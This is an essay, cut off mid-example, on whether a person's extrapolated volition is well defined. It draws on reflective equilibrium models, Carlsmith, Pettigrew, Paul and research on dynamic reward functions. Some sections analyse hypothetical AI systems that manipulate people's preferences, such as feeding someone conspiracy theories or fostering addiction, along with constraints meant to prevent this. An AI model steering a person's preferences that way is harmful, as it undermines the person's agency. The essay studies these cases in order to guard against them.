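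The order of the cases also substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which matters more for extrapolation. Suppose someone first considers pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, and condemns it. They then consider switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. To be consistent, they condemn that too, and conclude that it makes no moral difference whether a death is a means or a side effect. Had they considered the switch first, they might have approved of it, condemned the push, and concluded that the distinction is important. Either principle could then guide their judgements about war and medicine for years, so the order in which they happened to consider two cases could have a lasting effect on their values.

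A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), recruited hundreds of academics and compared those with graduate degrees in philosophy to those from other fields. It used the trolley cases and a version of a problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. In the original problem, some people choose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes described by deaths, with 400 dying for certain under the first, and a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second. The philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics to the effects of wording and order. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think of other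 versions of the case and other ways to describe it didn't reduce these effects.

Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) adds that the effect of order remained after allowing for how familiar philosophers were with the cases and how expert they considered themselves, and that later findings have confirmed it. But a pause during an experiment is very different from a year of thought. The students who reconsidered their imaginary retirement investments removed many inconsistencies once they saw their conflicting answers side by side. A philosopher who saw how they would have answered in the other order might remove theirs too.

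An extrapolator can make that comparison by running its model of Fred through the arguments in several orders. It can't try them all, because ten arguments have 3,628,800 orders, but a sample would show whether order much affects his conclusions. If it does, the sample measures the spread of his volition without reducing it. Some orders are plainly bad, such as teaching a proof before the definitions it uses, but a case for revenge and a case for forgiveness have no obviously correct order.

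### A model of reflective equilibrium

The idea of moving back and forth between judgements and principles comes from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe the method in much the same way in *Reflective equilibrium*. A person tries to systematize their initial views in a few principles, then adjusts the views and principles wherever they conflict until the person reaches an equilibrium. Whether this process has one end point depends on how the person makes the adjustments, which the usual descriptions leave vague.

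Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the description into a program. It starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, their negations, and the logical relations between them. A person's judgements, C, are the sentences they accept, and their theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The program scores each combination of judgements and theory by comparing it with the person's initial judgements, C₀:

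Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀).

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the judgements. It falls when the theory contradicts a judgement, fails to imply one, or implies something the person doesn't accept. *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. *Faithfulness* falls when the person drops or reverses an initial judgement, but not when they add a new one. The weights on these three measures, written α, add up to 1.

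The program finds the theory with the best score for the current judgements, then the judgements with the best score for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. It always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations and the score never falls. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with three initial judgements: a judge must not have an innocent person framed and executed to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The program selects the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle fits the first and third judgements but conflicts with the second, so the program reverses the second.

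Even one starting point can lead to two equally good results. Beisbart and colleagues give an example in abstract symbols, which we can illustrate with a nurse called Ruth. At first, she accepts all five judgements in the table. The principle "family before work" accounts for some of them, and "work before family" accounts for others.

| Ruth's initial judgement | If she puts family first | If she puts work first |
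|---|---|---|
| She should ring her sister every Sunday | Accepts | No view |
| She should spend every August with her parents | Accepts | Rejects |
| She should look after her health | Accepts | Accepts |
| She should apply to run her department | Rejects | Accepts |
| She should read medical journals at weekends | No view | Accepts |

In one run, the program first adopts "work before family", with the Sunday calls as a separate principle, and Ruth gives up her Augusts to match. A single principle then scores better, so the program drops the calls from the theory and, after that, from her judgements. At the first step, "family before work", with the weekend reading as a separate principle, would have scored equally well. The program chooses between the two at random, and the end states they lead to have equal scores.

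The tie in this example depends on perfect symmetry. If Ruth had started out opposed to running the department, "family before work" would have scored better. Few real people are so evenly balanced, so larger samples would be needed to show how often the model produces several results.

Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and chose two random sets of initial judgements for each, giving 26,000 starting points. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, a state with the highest possible score in which the theory implies all the person's judgements and nothing else. In 77 per cent of those cases (10,440), there was only one, but in the rest the same initial judgements led to more than one.

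Different starting points made a unique result much less likely. In 2,444 pairs, each set of initial judgements led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of those pairs (27 per cent). If the two sets were Ruth's judgements at 25 and at 70, she would usually reach different answers at the two ages. This probably exaggerates the problem for a real person, whose judgements at different ages have more in common than two random sets do. In the model, more similar starting points tended to produce more similar results.

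Reflection also reduced disagreement but did not remove it. The share of pairs whose judgements could be combined without contradiction rose from 7 to 31 per cent. In another 30 networks, Freivogel tried every possible set of initial judgements. A median of 870 sets per network reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria was only 22. But in every network, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several different views, but not every view.

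The simulations are less reassuring about path dependence than the 77 per cent suggests. They supply all the arguments at the start and revise whole sets of judgements at once, so the results can diverge only through ties. This means they can't show what would happen if Ruth heard one argument this year and another in ten years. Freivogel also expects more ties with realistic topics, which can easily involve more than a hundred sentences. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models a whole community, in which every member reached an equilibrium but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Ruth's selves at different ages might have the same difficulty, although they would presumably have more in common than the members of a community.

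### Choosing the procedure

Somebody also has to set the three weights. Ruth will keep most of her judgements if faithfulness has a high weight, but will give up many of them for a neat principle if systematicity does. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that every way of idealizing a person involves choices like this, and that making them already requires values.

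He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a part of the machine reserved for its goal. An extrapolator could make Clippy more intelligent while checking that its goal stayed the same. But nobody needs to extrapolate Clippy to learn its goal, because they can read it. People have no such part, only a mix of beliefs, desires and habits. If Ruth's values are by definition whatever a procedure derives from that mix, nobody can choose the procedure by checking that it preserves her values. Nor can they check it against an independent truth about value, because the definition assumes there isn't one.

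Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Anyone extrapolating the altruist's values has to decide whether the extrapolated self reads it. The altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would say afterwards that it had shown them a better way to live.

Carlsmith first considers whether one procedure is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Giving people full information is the most plausible candidate, because it keeps them from being mistaken about what they are choosing. But if facts can't tell Ruth what to want for its own sake, more facts won't settle how much weight to give family against work, or explain why she should decide when calm instead of when moved. Carlsmith also considers borrowing standards such as simplicity from science. Simple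 theories in science often turn out to be true, but a simple account of Ruth's values has no similar advantage if there is no independent truth about them.

We could instead use whatever procedure Ruth favours now, as in Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But she may be torn between procedures too. Telling her to choose with her favourite one would be like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it with the best one. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should overrule her other values. If she learned that her chosen method would make her stop caring about her sister, she might reasonably reject it, but a rule that treated her present choice as final would not let her.

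The remaining possibility is to use the procedure Ruth would choose if she were already idealized. This is circular unless we say how to idealize her. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it excludes very little, because someone who brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky recognises the same circularity in the word "wiser", since one can't define wisdom as whatever one would choose if one were wiser. As he puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He therefore begins with changes that we can describe without the word, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and only then asks what the person counts as wiser. This makes the definition usable but doesn't guarantee a single result, because the first step still depends on which facts the extrapolator supplies and how it speeds up the person's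 thinking.

He accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each best by its own standard, or might all lead to nearly the same place. If there were several attractors, he would ask whether one obviously stood out, and otherwise accept any that made the world a good place to live. That may be good enough for someone designing the first version of a system, but it helps Ruth less if she would run a hospital department at one end point and live with her sister at another, and both lives would be good.

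More checking doesn't avoid the choice either. Carlsmith considers defining Ruth's values as what ten copies of her would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies approving every step. A hundred copies might find a mistake that ten would miss, and those hundred would need checking too. An extrapolator with limited resources can stop when further checks no longer justify the resources they use. But a definition needs a reason to stop at one point instead of another, and Carlsmith doubts there is one.

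### Many versions of one person

Even with a fixed procedure, an extrapolator has to decide which version of Ruth to start from. Sobel points out that a person's outlook changes over time, so the fully informed version of them at one age may give different advice from the version at another. Muehlhauser and Williamson call this the "too many voices" objection. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and assuming that all the versions would agree needs an argument. Combining their advice requires a way to weigh, say, what a young Ruth gains against what an old one loses. Economists have a similar problem when they compare the well-being of different people.

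Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a parliamentary model, inspired by Nick Bostrom. The extrapolator simulates versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and make trades. The model also avoids Sobel's worries about amnesia, because nobody has to live through every life and remember them all. But no member will have experienced every possible life, so members may misjudge lives unlike their own. In his comment on the text, Yudkowsky values the idea more as a workable-sounding way to get one answer from several volitions, even within one person, than as an ultimate theory of ethics.

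Suppose Ruth is 45, and the extrapolator appoints versions of her from ages 25, 45 and 70 to decide whether she should run the department and whether she should move in with her sister. The table shows how much each version thinks Ruth would gain or lose, with 0 for leaving things as they are.

| Version of Ruth | Run the department | Move in with her sister |
|---|---|---|
| From age 25 | +5 | −1 |
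| From age 45 | −2 | −2 |
| From age 70 | −1 | +5 |

If the three versions vote on each question separately, both proposals lose by two votes to one. But the youngest and oldest can agree to support each other's proposal. Both proposals then pass, giving the youngest and oldest 4 points each and the middle version −4. The two don't need to know how their points compare with each other's, because each only has to compare the result of the deal with what she would get without it.

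The middle version can break up this deal. She offers to support the department if the youngest opposes the move, which gives the youngest 5 points instead of 4 and the middle version −2 instead of −4. The middle and oldest versions would then both be better off with neither proposal, which is where they started. Each outcome loses to another by two votes to one, so the result in this example no longer depends on the order of arguments, but on which deals are binding and who makes the last offer.

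Changing one member can remove the cycle and change the result. In some of Ruth's many possible futures, she comes to value solitude. Suppose the extrapolator appoints a 70-year-old from one of those futures who would score both proposals at −1. Two members now oppose both proposals and have nothing to gain from a trade, so neither passes. Suppose instead that the extrapolator keeps the original 70-year-old but replaces the middle version with a second 25-year-old who has the same scores as the first. Running the department then passes, the move fails, and no deal could win a majority for any other outcome.

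Appointing future versions of Ruth in proportion to how likely they are would give more votes to the preferences she is likely to acquire, whether or not they are good guides to her volition. It also wouldn't determine how many seats her past selves should have. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that if most possible lives would drive a person insane, appointing versions at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Excluding those versions is sensible, but deciding who else to exclude requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a procedure. The parliament can therefore reach a decision when its members disagree, but this doesn't show that the decision was Ruth's all along.

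### Acting without a single answer

An extrapolator may be useful without finding a single answer. Carlsmith notes that some conclusions seem to hold across almost every plausible version of a person. For instance, few versions, if any, would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if the versions disagreed about much else. Similarly, some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how much hair a person has to lose to count as bald. Carlsmith thinks these clear cases may be a good reason to tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the rest.

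How much the extrapolator can do for Ruth then depends on what counts as agreement between her two equilibria. The only one of the five original judgements that both include is that she should look after her health. If the extrapolator can also act on a judgement that one equilibrium supports and the other leaves open, it can remind her to ring her sister and suggest journals for the weekend. But it can't use either rule to decide what to do about her Augusts or the department, the questions she most needs help with.

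In such cases, Yudkowsky proposes leaving options open and waiting for a decision. When a volition is too unpredictable or contradictory, he wants a young AI to leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely, rather than guess. An AI extrapolating Ruth's preferences could ask her. Waiting does little harm if she can apply to run the department any year, but if applications close on Friday, waiting amounts to turning the job down. The AI might be able to get the deadline extended, but it can't always keep both options open.

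A further reply is that reflection partly creates the answer instead of finding it. Carlsmith favours a view closer to existentialism, on which people have to create some of their values by choosing, and may ignore the advice of their extrapolated selves. A friend of his found it distressing that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it.

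Leaving such choices to further reflection is reasonable for someone with no firm views on the question. If reflection leads to a single answer, they will find it, and if it doesn't, no result is better than another. But a person who already cares deeply about their family has something to lose, because reflection might replace that commitment with one that is no better supported. The more confident they are in a value, the more reason they have to use only procedures that are likely to preserve it.

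If Carlsmith is right, even a perfect model of Ruth may not show whether she should put family or work first, because she hasn't yet decided. The extrapolator can still describe both lives accurately and let her choose between them. If she then decides against running the department, that decision becomes part of the evidence about her. When that one judgement is reversed and the weights stay the same, Beisbart and colleagues' program no longer produces a tie, and the result is that she puts family first.

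## Whether the extrapolated self is still the same person

Ruth would be recognisably the same person whether she ran a hospital department or lived with her sister, but extrapolation can take people much further from who they are now. Yudkowsky wrote that by the time the hunter-gatherer Fred had learned enough to say what code a benevolent AI should have, he would have rejected many beliefs that everyone around him holds. Suppose this educated Fred wants the AI to let people edit their own memories. It is hard to say in what sense the Fred who is out hunting today wants that.

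The engineer is still Fred in the everyday sense, because he has the same parents and remembers the same childhood. But a Fred who had become addicted to heroin would also be Fred in that sense, and few of us would let him decide whether to give heroin to Fred today. The extrapolator has to know whether the later self has the authority to speak for the present one. Rosati questioned whether ideal advisors have this authority.

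### Three tests

*Continuity* requires that the later self developed gradually from the present one. *Recognition* requires that the present person would accept what the later self wants if someone explained it. *Endorsement* requires that the later self approves of how they have changed. The table applies these tests to five changes.

| Change to Fred | Continuity | Recognition | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
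| He learns where the diamond is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He loses his hatred of Steve over years of reflection | Yes | Probably, after much argument | Yes |
| He loses his hatred of Steve overnight, through surgery | No | Probably, after much argument | Yes |
| He trains for years and becomes an AI engineer | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| He becomes addicted to heroin, dose by dose | Yes | No | Yes, while addicted |

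Continuity has some value as a safeguard. Yudkowsky's notion of distance includes how far the extrapolation went "by firm steps", and an extrapolator that moves in steps can check each one for errors. But addiction also develops gradually, and surgery might suddenly free Fred from a hatred he has wanted to lose for years.

Small changes can also add up to replace almost all of a person's beliefs and desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct psychological links, such as a belief or intention that a person keeps from one time to another, from overlapping chains of such links. Suppose each year of education replaces a random tenth of Fred's beliefs and desires. The chain never breaks, because he keeps 90 per cent from one year to the next, but after twenty years he has only about 12 per cent of the originals (0.9^20). An extrapolator could require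 that he keep some minimum, but it would have to give some attitudes more weight than others, because Fred's love for his daughter has more to do with who he is than his opinion about the best wood for arrows.

Recognition gives the right answer about heroin, since Fred would refuse it if he understood what addiction would do to him. But it is unclear what counts as an explanation. Nobody could explain the design of an AI to a hunter-gatherer in an afternoon. If the explanation takes years, the hunter-gatherer will have become the engineer by the time he accepts it, and recognition will have turned into endorsement. The same problem arises for any conclusion at Yudkowsky's medium distance.

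The extrapolator could instead ask each version of Fred to approve the next step. But an addict approves of the next dose, so this only works if Fred refuses the first one, and he may not refuse it unless he considers where the steps lead. He may be able to judge that without understanding the result, much as a patient can trust a surgeon. He might accept the advice of a future self who had studied for years and still cared about his family. He would then recognise the method by which he changed, though not the memory-editing machine he eventually asked for.

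The endorsement test does worst because all five later Freds approve, so it rules out none of them, not even the heroin addict. It is reasonable to discount the addict's approval on the grounds that addiction damages judgement, but that requires a standard of good judgement that the later self's approval doesn't provide.

Endorsement can also fail when nothing has damaged the later self's judgement. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby and currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits two weeks, there is no such risk. Her present values clearly favour waiting. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. Her later self would approve of either choice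 out of an admirable love for her child.

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has been planning a novel for five years and would regret her choice whether or not she wrote it. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had.

An obvious fix is to require approval from both the present and the later self. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a version of this from the debate about nudges, small changes in how someone presents options to steer a choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off by their own judgement afterwards. In a later paper, Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people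 should approve of it both before and after. This requirement excludes heroin and means Deborah should wait. It also excludes Fred's training as an engineer, unless he can approve of it before he understands it.

### Values a person cannot judge in advance

Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes no explanation could be enough. A transformative experience, in her sense, teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and changes what they care about most. Having a first child may do both. Her imaginary example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and no human could understand what it is like. You can't imagine the life well enough to know how much you would value it, and your friends' enthusiasm may just be an effect of becoming a vampire.

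Paul concludes that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by comparing what each outcome would be like for them. She suggests they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. An extrapolator might be better informed, because it could model a Fred who had already had the experience. But it couldn't give the present Fred what he would need to assess the modeled Fred's advice, so recognition would fail even if he were willing to listen.

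Pettigrew examines one reply, which is to treat unknown future values like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would give parenthood a value of 50 and a 30 per cent chance that she would give it a value of −40. Its expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 40 = 23. This calculation accounts for her uncertainty about her later values but doesn't settle whether those values should count in a decision she makes now.

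Pettigrew's book is about that second problem. His character Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values directing her own work almost as much as conforming, so the conservation job would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. As a police officer, she would come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

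As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes it, Pettigrew's solution takes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. Suppose Aneri's present values give conservation 70 and police work 30, and the values she would acquire in the police give police work 72. If w is the weight on her later self, police work is worth

30(1 − w) + 72w = 30 + 42w.

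Conservation is worth 70 whatever the weight w, because her values would not change in that job. She should therefore join the police only if w is above about 0.95. If she cared only about matching her job to her later values, she would join the police for a gain of two points.

The result depends on measuring both selves on the same scale. In standard decision theory, doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change what they choose, so a later Aneri whose scores were all doubled, with police work at 144 instead of 72, would make the same choices. But the weight at which police work wins would fall from 0.95 to 0.35, and we can't tell from either Aneri's choices which scale to use.

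One set of weights also probably wouldn't suit every decision. Pettigrew's Erik can pay £50 now for a £6,000 trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety, when he would go on them, so his later tastes should presumably decide. Fernando can bind himself to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity, knowing that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His present values have a better claim to decide than Erik's present tastes, because they concern what he thinks is important and not what he will enjoy. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who makes a similar promise to give away his land. He asks his wife to hold him to it even if he later begs her not to, and tells her to think of the man who has lost these ideals as someone else.

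An extrapolator could follow this pattern by giving later selves more say over a person's pleasures and the present self more say over their ideals. But their ideals may be what they most need to reconsider. If the young nobleman had been devoted to keeping his serfs, the same promise would have protected that ideal.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how someone can work towards values they don't yet grasp. A person might take a music class because they suspect that classical music has more to offer than they can hear yet. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning provisional and held in the expectation that a better understanding will replace them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups her with Paul among philosophers who find no rational basis for decisions that change the self, but her book defends aspiration as a rational way of acquiring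 new values.

A person's present aspirations are evidence of how they want to change. Fred aspires to become a being who hates nobody, so an extrapolation that frees him from hatred continues something he has started. He doesn't aspire to become an AI engineer, though he may want to become a wise elder who can protect his people, and some of the education would serve that aim. Aspirations can still be misguided. Like the music student, a recruit to a violent sect may sense that there is more in its teachings than they can see yet, and study them just as patiently.

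### Scoring by the first, current or last self

In a standard Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting over time, one fixed reward function scores every action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* introduces a *dynamic reward* version, in which the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. An AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Each θ gives a score to every action, including actions taken while the person is in a different state, so the best course of action is undefined until someone chooses which version of the person should evaluate the actions.

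In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. The conspiracy theorist scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over two and three steps are as follows.

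| Who scores the actions | Do nothing, 2 steps | Show theories, 2 steps | Do nothing, 3 steps | Show theories, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first Bob | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| The current Bob at each step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The last Bob | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

The first Bob always favours doing nothing, while the last always favours being made into a conspiracy theorist. If the current Bob scores each step, the answer depends on how far ahead the AI plans, because the first theory loses 100 points and the AI needs two more steps for a net gain.

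Scoring by the last Bob is the endorsement test. Scoring by the first Bob is close to recognition, except that nobody explains anything to him, and it protects whatever outlook he starts with. If he begins as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that follows his first self will keep him one, and will turn him back into one if he returns to his natural state by chance.

A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would trust the energetic Diana and the natural Bob, but any rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. The difference comes from what we know about exercise and conspiracy theories, which the model leaves out.

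Real feedback can be just as ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift gradually over time. Their earlier judgements are a better guide if they have stopped considering all the information, but their later ones are better if they have been working out what they think. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests reweighting the feedback after a legitimate change and using training methods that tolerate noise when the answers only fluctuate, but someone has to decide which has happened.

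*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* classifies coherent extrapolated volition as a *privileged reward*, because everything would be scored from one ideal cognitive state, θ\*. This avoids leaving the decision to Bob's final self, but it requires choosing θ\*, which Bob may never be able to reach. Even with the right θ\*, the highest-scoring choice could be to turn someone into a person who hates the result. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that privileges this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, although he will dislike every day of it.

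The most cautious rule allows only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because the natural Bob objects to everything else. The same rule leaves Diana on the couch. Adding an ideal Bob or Diana would make the rule stricter, because that self could also veto policies.

### Endorsement with other constraints

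Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this cautious rule would usually recommend doing nothing. They accept that AI systems will change people's preferences, and propose limits on how. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while satisfying five constraints. One of them, *reflective endorsement*, judges the whole course of events τ from the person's final preference state θ_T:

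D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the AI may cause. Dissatisfaction is high if the final self would prefer some readily available change to what happened. Kanwal and Tran use this backward look because people often regret satisfying a momentary want and are later glad of things that felt like sacrifices at the time. But θ_T belongs to the final Bob, so a contented conspiracy theorist or heroin addict satisfies the constraint. They also mention judging over a period instead of at one moment. That would help if the addict recovered during the period and regretted the addiction, but not if they stayed content throughout.

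The other constraints have to make up for this weakness. *Inner coherence* limits conflict between four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It counts against an addiction that the person hates. But it doesn't specify which layer should change, so an AI could also satisfy it by changing the person's values until the person welcomed the craving, as Frankfurt's willing addict does.

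*Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't increase on average. An AI can then no longer feed Bob the conspiracy theories if they are false. The constraint still allows the AI to get someone addicted to heroin if that person knows all the facts about the drug, because it deliberately leaves out moral disagreement.

*Bounded influence* offers more protection. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline, such as leaving the person alone. The distance between the two must stay below a limit, δ_max, at every step, and the sum over all steps must stay within a budget, B. If Fred would never have taken heroin on his own, addicting him would move his preferences far from the baseline, so the constraint forbids it.

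It may also rule out Fred's education. Suppose the limit is 5 and becoming an engineer would put him 40 away from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran present δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each moment, so Fred could never be more than 5 away, however slowly he learned. A change of 1 that he keeps for a hundred steps also uses up 100 of the budget, so the constraint penalises a small permanent improvement more heavily than a larger change that soon wears off.

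Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would do for education. Fred's training might pass with a tutor as the baseline. But whoever picks the baseline has decided that education is an acceptable influence and heroin isn't. If Fred is already addicted, a baseline of leaving him alone limits how much the AI may help him recover. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline isn't enough in cases such as addiction, where protecting a person's agency may require intervening.

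The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. Addiction closes off options, so the constraint counts against causing it. However, Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the constraint, and it matters less as the AI becomes more confident about what the person wants, which is a problem because a settled addict's preferences are easy to estimate.

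Their definition of well-being alone may exclude heroin, because it includes objective dimensions of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. Like Nussbaum's list of capabilities, these dimensions could be a good reason to keep heroin from Fred without being part of his volition. The constraints should stop an AI from addicting a healthy person who would otherwise stay healthy, but they don't determine whether educating the hunter-gatherer counts as developing him or as turning him into someone else.

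### What in a person can become wise

All of these tests assume that something in Fred can grow wiser. A more basic objection to coherent extrapolated volition is that nobody has a theory of what that something is. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the whole Earth and a better planning program would clean more floors, but it would never wonder whether clean floors matter. A person who has always followed convention can come to see conventions as useful but not ultimately important. More knowledge and faster thinking don't explain the difference, since the robot could have both.

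Without such a theory, the extrapolator can't tell whether its model of Fred contains the part that could become wise. A table of how often he uses one word after another surely doesn't, and a complete copy of his brain presumably does, but it is unclear how much detail is enough. It also isn't obvious why the extrapolator should consult what the later Fred wants and ignore, say, what he dreams about, since both come from the same mind. We may not be able to spot a mistake by looking at the answers, because advice from a much wiser Fred might seem as strange to us as the output of a faulty model.

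One could reply that people recognised growing wisdom in their friends and children long before anyone had a theory of it. That ability may be enough for short extrapolations, which Fred can check for himself. It is less reassuring for the engineer he might become after twenty years in a simulation, because the simulation's designers also choose the world he learns from. Suppose they believe in astrology and make the planets govern people's lives in that world. Fred learns this gradually and is glad to know it. The present Fred, who already looks for omens in the sky, would accept it if someone explained it to him. The later Fred passes all three tests, although he is wrong about the real planets.

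## Whether a person can be extrapolated alone

The simulation that taught Fred astrology misled him because its designers supplied everything he learned from, including the other people in it. An extrapolator could try to avoid such mistakes by working from the person alone. Suppose it has a complete scan of the brain of Ruth, the nurse who is torn between her family and her work. It knows all of natural science but has no information about any other human being, which rules out books, records of what anyone else has said or chosen, and findings from psychology.

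Some of a person's mistakes can be corrected without considering anyone else. If Ruth mistakes bleach for water, chemistry is enough to correct her belief. It is much harder to work out this way whether she would still want to run her department if she knew what her colleagues thought of the idea, or how she would see the choice after years of talking to people who had chosen differently.

Other people matter to extrapolating Ruth's preferences in at least three ways, besides serving as statistical evidence about her. They help determine what her words and concepts mean, many of her wants concern them, and they would take part in much of her thinking. In each case, knowing nothing about them could make extrapolation impossible, bias it, or only make it less certain. An extrapolator that is only uncertain can report a large spread and hold back, but if it is biased, it may be confident in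 a wrong answer.

### What a person's words mean

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), the philosopher Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. When his thigh begins to hurt, he concludes that the arthritis has spread there. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

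Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and the same brain, in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh as well as of the joints. There, what he tells the doctor is true. Burge concludes that the second man has a different concept and never believed that he had *arthritis* in his thigh, though he differs from the first only in how the people around him use the word.

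A scan would therefore be the same for both men. Suppose each says he most wants a cure for arthritis. Natural science can describe every ailment of the joints and thighs, but the extrapolator can't use it to find out which of them the word covers. Not knowing this does little harm here, because both men want to be rid of their pain and would welcome any treatment that worked. The extrapolator can rely on the reason for the request rather than the word, as it did with the friend who asked for orange juice.

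Some philosophers reply to Burge that thoughts also have a *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the head and which the two men share. The extrapolator doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the man is willing to let doctors correct him whatever concept he started with. What he would say if he knew more therefore depends on what the doctors would tell him.

The gap matters more when a person's reasons don't identify what they want. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, although he meant different trees by the two words. Suppose Ruth has the same vague picture of both trees, and wants an elm planted on her grave because her grandmother had one. The extrapolator knows all the botany of both species, but can't find out which one English speakers call an elm. It would have to guess which tree she wants, although anyone with a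 dictionary could look it up.

Customs create the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual picture of alignment as "solipsistic" because it considers only one person's intent and one machine's behaviour. They argue that what is appropriate among strangers depends on conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. These conventions are often arbitrary, and people can follow them without being able to state them, as they do when choosing how close to stand to someone in conversation. Ruth's habits are some evidence of the customs where she lives. But if she wants to be polite to patients from a country she has never visited, the extrapolator can establish that she wants this without learning what it requires.

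So not knowing other people's usage makes many results a little less certain. The extrapolator can still complete a want unless Ruth herself would defer to what others mean or do.

### Wants that depend on other people

Ruth wants her sister to be well. The scan can show how much this matters to Ruth, but not whether her sister is lonely or would like to share a house. The extrapolator has Ruth's values and is missing only facts, so it can still give conditional advice, such as that Ruth should offer to move in if her sister would welcome it.

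The missing facts can also decide what a person wants overall. Take Anna, who is deciding whether to retire to the coast with her husband, Karl. Anna's own taste gives the move a score of −2, and Karl's gives it 6. Each also cares half as much about the other's overall satisfaction as about their own taste. If u_A and u_K are how much Anna and Karl want the move, all things considered, then

u_A = −2 + 0.5 × u_K

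u_K = 6 + 0.5 × u_A.

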